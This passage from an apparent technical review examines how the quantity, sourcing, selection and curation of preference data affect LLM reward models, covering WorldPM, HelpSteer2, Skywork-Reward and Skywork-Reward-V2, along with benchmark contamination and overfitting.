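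The researchers also used their reward models to choose the best of 256 answers from a small chat model, and had LLM judges rate the choices on two benchmarks, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. As training went on, the reward models chose shorter answers. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, quality kept rising until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge picks the best output from a human point of view, the quality of the 72-billion-parameter model's choices peaked at 600,000 pairs. Whether more votes improve judgements of taste therefore depends partly on the criteria used to test them.

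*WorldPM-72B*, Qwen's public documentation for the model, generalizes this point. A judgement of taste averages many qualities, so if more training improves the model on some and worsens it on others, its overall performance can stay flat. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because any flat line could be the sum of a rising and a falling one. It can be tested only when annotators rate each quality separately, as in HelpSteer2. There, the loss did rise on complexity and verbosity, the two qualities most closely tied to length.

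### What forum voters are judging

Wang and colleagues treat forum votes as a broad record of human preference and regard the tests of taste as distorted. But the tests may be reasonable, and the votes may measure something else. Stack Exchange voters mostly judge which answer will solve a problem for later readers, and *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) notes that the network deletes overly subjective posts. Even 15 million Stack Exchange pairs may therefore contain little about what makes a reply pleasant, tactful or well suited to one person.

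Votes also depend on things other than the answer itself. Burghardt and colleagues analyzed votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that an answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words were among the best predictors of votes, especially when a question had many answers. Users also voted for an answer more after the asker accepted it, though its text was usually the same. WorldPM's scoring rule therefore counts acceptance twice, as an added vote and through the votes it attracts.

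In August 2009 Stack Exchange began listing answers with tied scores in random order instead of by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, estimated the causal effects of position and of the author's reputation, and found that ordinary regression had underestimated both by a factor of up to about two.

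These biases probably aren't the main reason for the third result. A reward model is given only the text, so the effects of position and reputation act mostly as random label noise. Such noise should slow all learning, but the same votes made WorldPM steadily better at finding flaws. A difference in what people value fits the pattern better, since most people agree that a factual error is bad but disagree about how long or formal a reply should be.

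Wang and colleagues also trained a model only on the discarded pairs where voters most strongly contradicted the filtering model. It agreed with just 37.3% of chat users' votes and 15.8% of RewardBench labels. Reversing all its choices would give 62.7% and 84.2%, about as good as a model trained on the approved pairs. The researchers concluded that the contradictory votes express real preferences and are not noise, but random votes would have produced the same result. Because the researchers chose pairs whose labels contradict the filtering model, every label is the opposite of that model's choice, and a model trained on them learns the reverse of the filter's judgement. The experiment does show that on those pairs the filtering model is a better guide to chat users' preferences than the forum voters are.

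Forum votes about taste give better evidence that the mismatch matters. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built 43,827 pairs from upvotes on short stories that Reddit users wrote to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them predicted 78% of held-out vote labels. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 such pairs reached 79% on a different set of test pairs. Reward models can learn taste from votes, at least when they are tested on the same readers' taste.

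More data didn't make up for careless pairing here either. Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 395,000 pairs without the age filter leveled off at 65% accuracy. Trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length balancing, it leveled off at 70% and was strongly biased toward long stories. Both results were worse than the same model achieved with the smaller set that had gone through both steps. The test pairs had also gone through both steps, which somewhat favors the smaller set.

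A larger model may not help much with taste either. *WritingPreferenceBench*, the test in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), contains pairs of error-free creative texts matched in length. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% on it, barely above chance. The one with 27 billion parameters scored 51.2% in Chinese, against 52.0% for a model with 8 billion from the same series. This comparison leaves out English because the larger model's published English scores are identical to those of an unrelated model in every category, which suggests a copying error. Much higher scores are possible, since one generative reward model with 7 billion parameters got 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

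The tests of taste also contain errors. In one Chatbot Arena example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the voter preferred a false proof about divisibility to a reply with a valid counterexample, and WorldPM scored the valid reply higher. But such errors can't explain why results didn't improve with more forum votes on the trained annotators' labels, which had strict quality control. The more likely explanation is still that forum voters and other people want different things.

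### Fine-tuning with few labels and with many

A model trained on forum votes may still be a good starting point for fine-tuning, even if the voters' taste differs from that of the intended readers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM on three existing preference datasets, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning the plain Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Each table cell gives percent accuracy without, then with, the forum votes, after style control. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over all 18 reward-model tests.

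| Model and test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chat users' votes (PPE) | 63.3 → 64.9 | 63.2 → 63.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| 7B, math (RM-Bench) | 70.7 → 76.0 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 76.6 → 80.4 |
| 7B, flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 |
| 7B, average gain | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 72B, chat users' votes (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
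| 72B, math (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| 72B, flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| 72B, average gain | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Forum votes help most when other labels are scarce. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the average gain in accuracy shrinks from 3.3 percentage points with 7,000 labelled pairs to almost nothing with 800,000. The decline is less regular for the 7-billion-parameter model, which gains about as much with 800,000 pairs as with 100,000. The three datasets differ in where their labels come from, so their size may not be the only cause. The paper's headline gains of 5% to 14% are relative to the starting accuracy, which makes them look larger than the gains in percentage points.

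Accuracy on chat users' votes rose by 1 to 2 points in most of these comparisons, although more forum votes had not lowered the loss on chat users' votes during pre-training. A few thousand labels were apparently enough to redirect some of what the model had learned. When the researchers fine-tuned earlier versions of the 72-billion-parameter model, the version trained on 5 million forum pairs already showed most of the benefit. With more pairs, scores kept rising on tests with correct answers but fluctuated on tests of taste.

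A developer with a small budget can usefully compare training on forum votes plus 7,000 labelled pairs with training on 800,000 labelled pairs alone. With 7 billion parameters, the first option is more accurate on flawed answers (86.6% against 83.4%), about as accurate on math (76.0% against 76.6%) and less accurate on chat users' votes (64.9% against 66.2%).

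## The case for small, carefully selected datasets

In 2024 several teams found that reward models trained on thousands or tens of thousands of well-chosen pairs could beat models trained on hundreds of thousands. The best-known example is Skywork-Reward, a set of about 80,000 pairs. Models trained on it scored higher on RewardBench than models trained on a widely used collection of 700,000. Most of the advantage came from using different sources of pairs, which raised the score by 4 to 5 points. Selecting pairs within those sources added only about 1 point.

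### When extra pairs stop helping

Shen and colleagues measured how much the benefit of extra preference pairs varies between datasets. They trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets, each with about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. The datasets were HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons from crowdworkers), UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4), a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF (safety). The base models had 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

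On held-out pairs from the same dataset, doubling the data improved accuracy most for SafeRLHF, by 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less than the smaller ones. Models trained on HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25% of its pairs to reach 95% of their final accuracy, while models trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half.

This makes HH-RLHF look more redundant than it is. If the full dataset gives an accuracy of 70%, 95% of that is 66.5%. Anthropic's researchers measured a gain of about 1 point per doubling of the data on their own comparisons, and at that rate a model would reach 66.5% with about a tenth of the pairs. A logarithmic law predicts this kind of early saturation.

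The RewardBench results are a bigger problem for the scale view. Adding pairs from the same dataset often left the score unchanged and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues concluded that a dataset's relevance to the task can matter more than its size.

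The experiment compares whole datasets, so it can't show whether picking the best pairs within a dataset helps. No single dataset was best at everything, which gives developers a reason to combine them.

### Ten thousand pairs with careful ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company Nvidia, provided stronger evidence for small datasets. Its dataset contains 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each. A 340-billion-parameter reward model, built on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 and trained on these answers, topped the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024 with a score of 92.0%.

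At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were too far apart. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement among the rest.

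Making a small dataset this way still takes a lot of rating work. The final set has about three ratings for each of 21,362 answers, and the team and its contractor discarded about as many ratings as they kept. The project therefore probably collected around 130,000 ratings, about twice the number of comparisons in OpenAI's summarization project.

Wang and colleagues compared datasets by training the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older sets of human judgements. The last column gives accuracy on a group of older test sets that RewardBench reports separately.

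| Training data | RewardBench | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | 66.1 | 67.7 |

The model trained on HelpSteer2 leads by 10 to 23 points on RewardBench but comes last on the older test sets. Some of the older test pairs come from HH-RLHF, which favors the model trained on that dataset, but the models trained on Open Assistant and the first HelpSteer also beat the HelpSteer2 model without that advantage. Wrong test labels don't fully explain the result either, since they would shrink a 10-point lead without erasing it. HelpSteer2's advantage therefore depends partly on what the test measures. Wang and colleagues say their data mainly train a model to tell good answers from excellent ones, which is close to what the harder chat questions in RewardBench require.

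A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), used even fewer pairs. It added direct comparisons of the same answers, in which people also said how strongly they preferred one. Removing comparisons on which people disagreed left 6,766 training pairs. A reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time.

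Using more of the information in each label helped reach that score. The standard Bradley-Terry loss gave 91.5%. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", gave 92.7%. Starting from a model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings gave 93.7%, and a final adjustment of the model's weights gave 94.1%. The model therefore learned from the earlier ratings as well as from the 6,766 pairs.

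### How the Skywork team chose its pairs

HelpSteer2 paid for new ratings. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead selected 81,973 pairs from seven public datasets that together held about 378,000. The table lists the sources of the selected pairs, as the paper describes them.

| Source | What the pairs compare | Pairs kept | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Answers to real users' prompts | 7,221 | People |
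| OffsetBias | Sound answers and polished answers with serious errors | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | Refusals and compliant answers | 6,709 | People |
| Magpie Ultra | Answers by Llama 3.1 405B | 27,785 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | Answers by Llama 3.1 70B | 29,682 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | Answers by Llama 3 70B | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | Answers by Llama 3 8B | 42 | ArmoRM |

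The four Magpie datasets made up more than 90% of the original pairs, and language models wrote all of their text. Magpie gave a chat model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model filled in a plausible question. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that rates several qualities and combines the ratings, then scored five answers to each question. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one.

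Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two answers. A pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.12 would rank above a pair with 0.17 and 0.09, even though the second pair has the wider gap. This ranking favors pairs in which even the rejected answer is fairly good. They found it worked in practice but did not claim it was the best possible rule.

ArmoRM often scored answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than those from the 70-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues considered this a bias, since stronger models usually write better answers. They corrected the ranking by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every Magpie Air score and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 version of Magpie Pro, and didn't test other values. Each of these datasets started with about 98,000 pairs, but the final selection included only 42 from Magpie Air and 2,030 from Magpie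 Pro. The correction does not affect the labels, because each label compares answers to the same question within one dataset.

Next, the team kept the top 30% of the math pairs and the top 30% of the coding pairs, but only the top 10% of everything else. Math therefore makes up half of the selected Magpie pairs and more than a third of the whole dataset.

The safety pairs went through a different filter. WildGuardMix records whether each prompt is harmful and whether each answer is a refusal. For harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, the team labeled the refusal as preferred. For harmless ones, such as a request for a cake recipe, it preferred the helpful answer. The filter had two stages:

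1. An early version of the reward model, trained on the other sources, already judged most of the ordinary safety pairs correctly. The team dropped these and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts were written to mislead a model.
2. Training on all the adversarial pairs damaged the model's general judgement more than it improved safety. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that the previous version of the model had judged correctly, which improved safety at almost no cost to general judgement.

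The second stage removes both mislabeled pairs and difficult pairs with correct labels, and the paper doesn't report how many of each. This stage also limits what the model can learn about safety, since an earlier version of the model already ranked every remaining pair correctly.

ArmoRM supplied 59,539 of the 81,973 labels, or about 73%, so Skywork-Reward is carefully selected but mostly not labeled by humans. Imitating ArmoRM can't fully explain the results, though. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 92.5% on RewardBench, against 90.8% for ArmoRM, and leads by more than 10 points on the harder chat questions.

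### Most of the gain came from changing the sources

Liu and colleagues trained models with 8 and 27 billion parameters on three datasets: their final 80,000 pairs, the 378,000 pairs from which they had selected these, and, for comparison, about 700,000 pairs that *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had assembled from eight public sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

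| Model and training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| 8B, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| 8B, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 27B, 700,000 pairs | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| 27B, 378,000 pairs | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| 27B, 80,000 pairs | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

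Liu and colleagues summarize these results as "quality over quantity", but the comparison combines two changes. Moving from the 700,000 pairs to the 378,000 changed the sources and raised the overall score by 4.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger. Selecting 80,000 pairs from the 378,000 added another 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

The baseline was fair. Dong and colleagues, who collected the 700,000 pairs, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them that averages 84.7% across the four categories. The Skywork team got a better result from the same pairs, though with a newer base model.

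Most of the gain from changing sources comes from Chat Hard, where the correct answer is paired with one that is almost as good or looks better than it is. Chat Hard has 456 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs but makes up a quarter of the overall score. The smaller model's accuracy on it rose by 17.2 points, which accounts for 4.3 of the 4.9 points gained overall. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 3.4 points in the smaller model and 3.1 in the larger.

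The fall in the ordinary chat category and the rise in Chat Hard probably have the same cause. In ordinary chat pairs, the better answer usually also looks better, so a reward model can do well by favoring polish. In Chat Hard pairs, polish is often misleading. Training a model to give polish less weight should therefore help on Chat Hard pairs and hurt slightly on ordinary ones. That trade is worthwhile for developers whose policies often write polished but wrong answers.

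The gain from selection is small enough that chance could explain part of it. On Chat Hard, the smaller model improved by 2.8 points (about 13 test pairs) and the larger by 3.9 (about 18). Reasoning didn't improve, even though the selection favored math and code. However, there was little room left above 96%.

The experiment also lacks a model trained on 80,000 pairs drawn at random from the 378,000. If a random sample had scored 2 points lower than the full set, as a gain of 1 point per doubling predicts, selection would have added about 3 points. If it had scored the same, as Shen and colleagues' RewardBench results suggest it might, selection would have added about 1. In either case, the smaller dataset did better because its mixture of sources suited RewardBench, not because it had fewer pairs. With that mixture, the team could discard nearly four-fifths of the pairs without losing accuracy.

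Small, carefully selected datasets are useful to developers with limited budgets. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 selected preference pairs beat a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 700,000 pairs by 4.4 points, and the smaller model costs less to train and run.

### Training pairs that resemble the test

Critics object that the selection may improve RewardBench scores rather than judgement in general. The clearest evidence concerns OffsetBias, one of the seven sources. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built its 8,504 pairs to correct reward models and LLM judges that favor attractive but wrong answers. In most pairs, a strong model wrote an answer with a deliberate error. For example, one answer fluently describes the kookaburra but calls it native to Korea.

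In the other 3,062 pairs, the rejected response is off-topic because GPT-4 wrote it for an altered version of the instruction. This method comes from LLMBar, an earlier test of LLM judges, and RewardBench's Chat Hard category includes the LLMBar questions made this way. Some of Skywork's training pairs were therefore made the same way as some of RewardBench's test pairs.

When Park and colleagues removed the off-topic pairs from the training data of an LLM judge, its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while its accuracy on two other tests hardly changed. They attributed the drop to the similar construction of the off-topic pairs and LLMBar. When they instead removed the pairs with deliberate errors, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on all three tests, which suggests that the judge learns something more general from those pairs.

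Adding OffsetBias alone also reproduces much of the pattern in the Skywork results. Park and colleagues trained a model on OffsetBias and some of the original data for Dong and colleagues' reward model, then merged the two models. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on Chat Hard but fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on ordinary chat. They warn that a dataset of counterexamples to one bias can introduce the opposite bias, and recommend using such a dataset only alongside other data.

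*HelpSteer2-Preference* found a related problem when it split the Chat Hard pairs by who or what had labeled them. It compared Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

| Part of Chat Hard | Labels from | Nvidia model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, written by hand | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar, answers to neighboring instructions | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
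| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar, instructions altered by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar, flawed outputs from GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The Skywork model leads by at most 2.2 points where people supplied the labels and by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model learned GPT-4's preferences from OffsetBias, which GPT-4 labeled. It may also have learned them indirectly through ArmoRM, which *HelpSteer2* lists among the reward models trained on data from GPT-4. Similar construction could explain the lead on the altered instructions, but not on MT-Bench.

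The comparison by Nvidia's researchers, who were competing for the top of the same leaderboard, shows that most of the Skywork model's lead on Chat Hard comes from agreement with GPT-4. It doesn't show that Skywork's data are poor, because even on the human-labeled parts, the Skywork model is slightly ahead of a model more than twice its size.

Much of the gain comes from one category, so it is a weak defense for Liu and colleagues to point out that a good RewardBench score requires balanced ability in chat, safety and reasoning. They also conclude that training data need to match the evaluation criteria closely, which is nearly what the critics allege.

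Some of the other categories are easier than they look. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that in RewardBench's math pairs the correct answer often appears in a box, while the wrong answer follows a heading. A reward model can learn this difference without checking any math. Lambert and colleagues had already warned in *RewardBench* (2024) that formatting in the reasoning section might reveal which answers were correct.

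*HelpSteer3-Preference* also shows that the best selection of data depends on the benchmark. Its 40,476 human-judged comparisons cover general questions, science, code and languages other than English. A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on the multilingual part, about a fifth of the data, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, against 78.5% when trained on all the data. On JudgeBench, the model trained on everything except the multilingual part did best, scoring 73.7%, against 68.9% when trained on all the data.

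Choosing pairs by topic didn't reliably help either. A model trained only on the code comparisons scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's coding questions, while one trained only on the science comparisons scored 68.5%. The annotators considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, but those questions test only correctness. With the same base model, HelpSteer2's human preferences produced better results on both of these newer benchmarks than Skywork's much larger set.

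### Test prompts in the training data

A second objection is that Skywork's data contained questions from the test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines dataset contamination as the intentional or unintentional use of evaluation data in training. While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 prompts from Magpie Ultra might overlap with the benchmark.

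The overlap appears to have been accidental. A language model generated Magpie's questions, and a model trained on a benchmark's prompts may reproduce them. The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* quotes Nathan Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, as saying that Meta had probably trained on some of the prompts, though the exact origin of each was unclear.

The maintainers supplied a program that detects long runs of words shared by training and test prompts. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other public datasets.

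| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000-pair collection | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork-Reward, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork-Reward, second version | 460 | 445 |

The second version leaves out the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, which reduces the dataset to about 77,000 pairs. Retraining on it raised the smaller model's score from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Liu and colleagues got almost the same results when they also removed the remaining matches from the other sources.

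Contamination usually raises scores, so removing it should have lowered them, but they rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's labels. If so, removing them also adapted the training data to the benchmark, because the program used the test prompts to select which pairs to drop. Retraining also used a small validation set to determine when to stop, which may account for some of the improvement.

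The evidence still suggests that contamination did not produce Skywork's high scores. The 700,000-pair collection matches more of the test prompts and gives much worse results. The overlap also involves only prompts, so a model trained on a test question still has to judge two answers that probably weren't in its training data. However, the search may miss some overlap, because a reworded question or one with different numbers can test the same thing without sharing a long run of words. Malik and colleagues used new human prompts in RewardBench 2 partly to avoid overlap with training data.

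### Higher scores that the team didn't trust

After releasing its models, the Skywork team inspected the 80,000 pairs by hand and filtered them again with several language models. Training on the remaining 66,000 pairs raised the RewardBench score to 94.9% for the smaller model and 96.3% for the larger. These gains of about 2.5 points are larger than those from the original selection.

Liu and colleagues did not release these models. They wanted to test them further in policy training, and wrote that the scores might reflect overfitting to RewardBench instead of better judgement. A team can overfit this way without training on any test pairs, by trying several data filters and keeping the one with the highest benchmark score. Liu and colleagues had also compared eight loss functions on RewardBench before choosing the standard one.

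The team then added 20,000 carefully selected pairs from the Magpie data it had discarded. The scores rose again, to 95.5% and 96.8%, so the first selection had removed useful pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, from the same team, later applied selection to tens of millions of pairs.

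## The case for selecting pairs at large scale

Skywork-Reward-V2 (July 2025) is the best evidence that more preference pairs help only once someone has removed or corrected the badly labelled ones, a view between the two described so far. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the 26 million pairs they kept out of 40 million, and it beat every earlier open reward model on all seven tests they used, counting the two parts of PPE separately. Adding millions of uncurated pairs hardly changed the score. ICLR 2026 accepted the paper under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

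The pairs came from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of them, and nearly three-quarters involve coding tasks or requests for information. The team first tried generating new answers to the prompts, but this cost too much, so it could change only the labels and the choice of pairs.

### Stage 1: human labels as a guide for language models

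The first stage handled fewer than a million pairs, starting from the second version of the 80,000-pair Skywork-Reward set. Before anyone labeled a pair, a language model described it, giving the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good answer, and instructions for judging that pair. People checked 500 of these descriptions and found the task type right in 96% and the objectivity rating right in 87%.

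The team then repeated four steps:

1. People verify some of the pairs under written rules. Their labels form the gold set, which serves as a test. Language models label other pairs, which form the silver set, used for training.
2. The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver set and tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, the team searches the pool of unverified pairs for similar ones and takes more of them where the reward model did badly.
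4. Several language models label the new pairs. Each model sees up to eight similar pairs that people have already labelled, and votes more than once. The team combines the votes within each model and then across models. New human labels go into the gold set and new machine labels into the silver set.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the gold label:

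k = 8, if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the reward model makes the right choice with a confidence of 0.7, the team retrieves 3 similar pairs (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up). At a confidence of 0.95, it retrieves 1. A correct choice with a confidence just above 0.5 adds 4 pairs and any wrong choice adds 8, so a mistake always adds at least twice as many pairs as a correct choice. Similarity depends on the conversation and the description of the pair, not on the wording of the two answers.

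Random sampling would add many easy pairs, from which the reward model learns little. With the retrieval rule, the labelling budget goes to the kinds of question where the model is weak.

### Stage 2: automatic checks on the other 39 million pairs

The second stage needs no further human labels. It uses the best reward model from stage 1 and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

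If the best stage 1 model's choice matches a pair's existing label, the pair skips the LLM judges. Otherwise, the judges decide, again with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a further check, a pair passes if its original label matches the choice of the gold model and that of either the judges or the best stage 1 model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling. Across the whole project, 26 million of the 40 million pairs survived.

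A filter like this could spread the biases of the models that run it. To check, Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of its decisions. People agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs that the two reward models kept. Where the models reversed the label, people agreed with the reversal 92% of the time. When the team used its two 2024 reward models as the filter, these agreement rates were 71% and 60%.

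These rates give a rough idea of how bad the public labels were. If they hold for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million rejected ones, the share of original labels that people would endorse is

(26 × 0.86 + 14 × 0.08) / 40 = 0.59

That is not far above the 50% expected from random labels. The true figure may be higher, because the filter also rejects some pairs whose labels are right or debatable. Even so, curation probably removed or corrected millions of wrong labels, and about one in seven of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

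### More pairs helped only after curation

The main experiment on quantity and quality used an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores during stage 1, each from a separate reward model trained on all the pairs gathered up to that round. The last two columns come from a later experiment in which a reward model and LLM judges filtered the same pairs without human-labelled examples.

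| Round | No curation | Curated | Curated, rejected pairs flipped | No human guidance | No human guidance, rejected pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Eight rounds of extra pairs raised the score by 2 points without curation and by 8 points with it, although the curated sets were smaller. Stage 2 then added another 12 million pairs. The score kept rising with curation, but without it the resulting model was no better than the one trained on the starting set.

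The flat curve suggests that many of the label errors favor the same kind of answer, such as one with a certain format, so adding pairs reinforces the mistake along with the useful signal. Random errors alone would not easily explain the curve, because a model can average them out over 12 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues report that the largest gains came in stage 2, which added by far the most pairs. Stage 1 produced much larger gains per pair. The released model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages about 86 on the six benchmark scores available during the early experiments. It scores 7 points higher than the curated model after round 8 but used at least 26 times as much data, so the gain was at most about 1.5 points per doubling. The earlier studies of human comparisons found 1 to 2 points per doubling. Curation seems to have restored the usual slow gains from adding data, but not to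 have made them faster.

The paper's most quoted result is that 1.8% of the 16 million pairs, or about 290,000, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion. This result comes from one point in a single training run. The filters that chose those pairs also depended on all the human labelling in stage 1, so the result doesn't show that a team could match the 70-billion-parameter model by curating 290,000 pairs from scratch. The table has better evidence that curated data can take a model past the larger one. A separately trained model averaged 74.0 after one round of curation, compared with about 73 for the 70-billion-parameter model on the same benchmarks.

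### Correcting labels by flipping them

If a rejected pair's label is wrong, swapping its two answers corrects it at no extra cost. In the stage 1 experiment, adding the flipped pairs raised the score by 2 to 5 points in every round. In the final models, adding flipped pairs from the 14 million rejected ones raised the seven-test average from 85.7 to 88.6.

Flipping labels worked only with human guidance. When a reward model and LLM judges chose which labels to flip without human-labelled examples, the flipped pairs lowered the score slightly in most rounds and never added more than 0.3 points. This may be because a filter whose rejections are right only 60% of the time would introduce two wrong labels for every three it corrected.

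Filtering and flipping together amount to relabelling, because every label ends up matching the filter's choice. The reward model therefore learns the filter's judgement, as it partly did with the filtered Quora votes in WorldPM. The human checks show that the filter's judgement was usually sound on the sampled pairs.

The LLM judges' results also fit this reading. Liu and colleagues combined all the language models from their labelling system into one judge, which averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, almost the same as the reward model trained on 26 million pairs, which averaged 85.7. The combined judge was clearly better on answers that a key or program can check, scoring 87.8% on JudgeBench against the reward model's 80.0%. The reward model was better at matching human votes and ignoring style. A single model with 8 billion parameters was thus about as accurate as a large group of much bigger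 models, and it costs far less to run.

The team describes the benefit of flipping as purely empirical because it had no budget to verify the rejected pairs thoroughly. Some of those pairs may reflect minority tastes rather than mistakes, and flipping them would train the reward model to treat those tastes as wrong.

### What annotators need in order to label well

Liu and colleagues tested each part of their pipeline separately in the first round only, because a full repeat would take months of labelling. Filtering new pairs with LLM judges alone improved on the starting model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering them with human annotators improved on it by 2.3 points. Giving the LLM judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over plain LLM filtering.

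A second experiment varied what the human annotators were shown. The same people labelled three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks.

| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also the machine-written description of the pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full written rules | 74.2 |

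Human judgement alone produced a gain of only 0.4 points. That gain could come from the pairs rather than the labels, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The full set of tools and rules made a difference of 3.2 points, well outside that range.

People without tools often can't tell which of two technical answers is right. On the objective pairs in the gold set, annotators without language models matched 81% of the gold labels, LLM judges guided by human-labelled examples matched 93%, and unguided LLM judges matched 75%. This comparison favors methods similar to those used to make the gold labels, which came from people working with the full tools, but it is consistent with the scores in the table.

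Part of the 2.3-point gain credited to human curation comes from better tools. For many objective pairs, a language model first checked each answer, and the annotator saw its verdict while reading the answers. Annotators could also consult reasoning models and search the web, while many of the LLM judges had no web access. Liu and colleagues say they could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole collection, and they leave open whether such models could replace the annotators. The 0.1-point result is for LLM judges from the first half of 2025, many of them much weaker than current ones.

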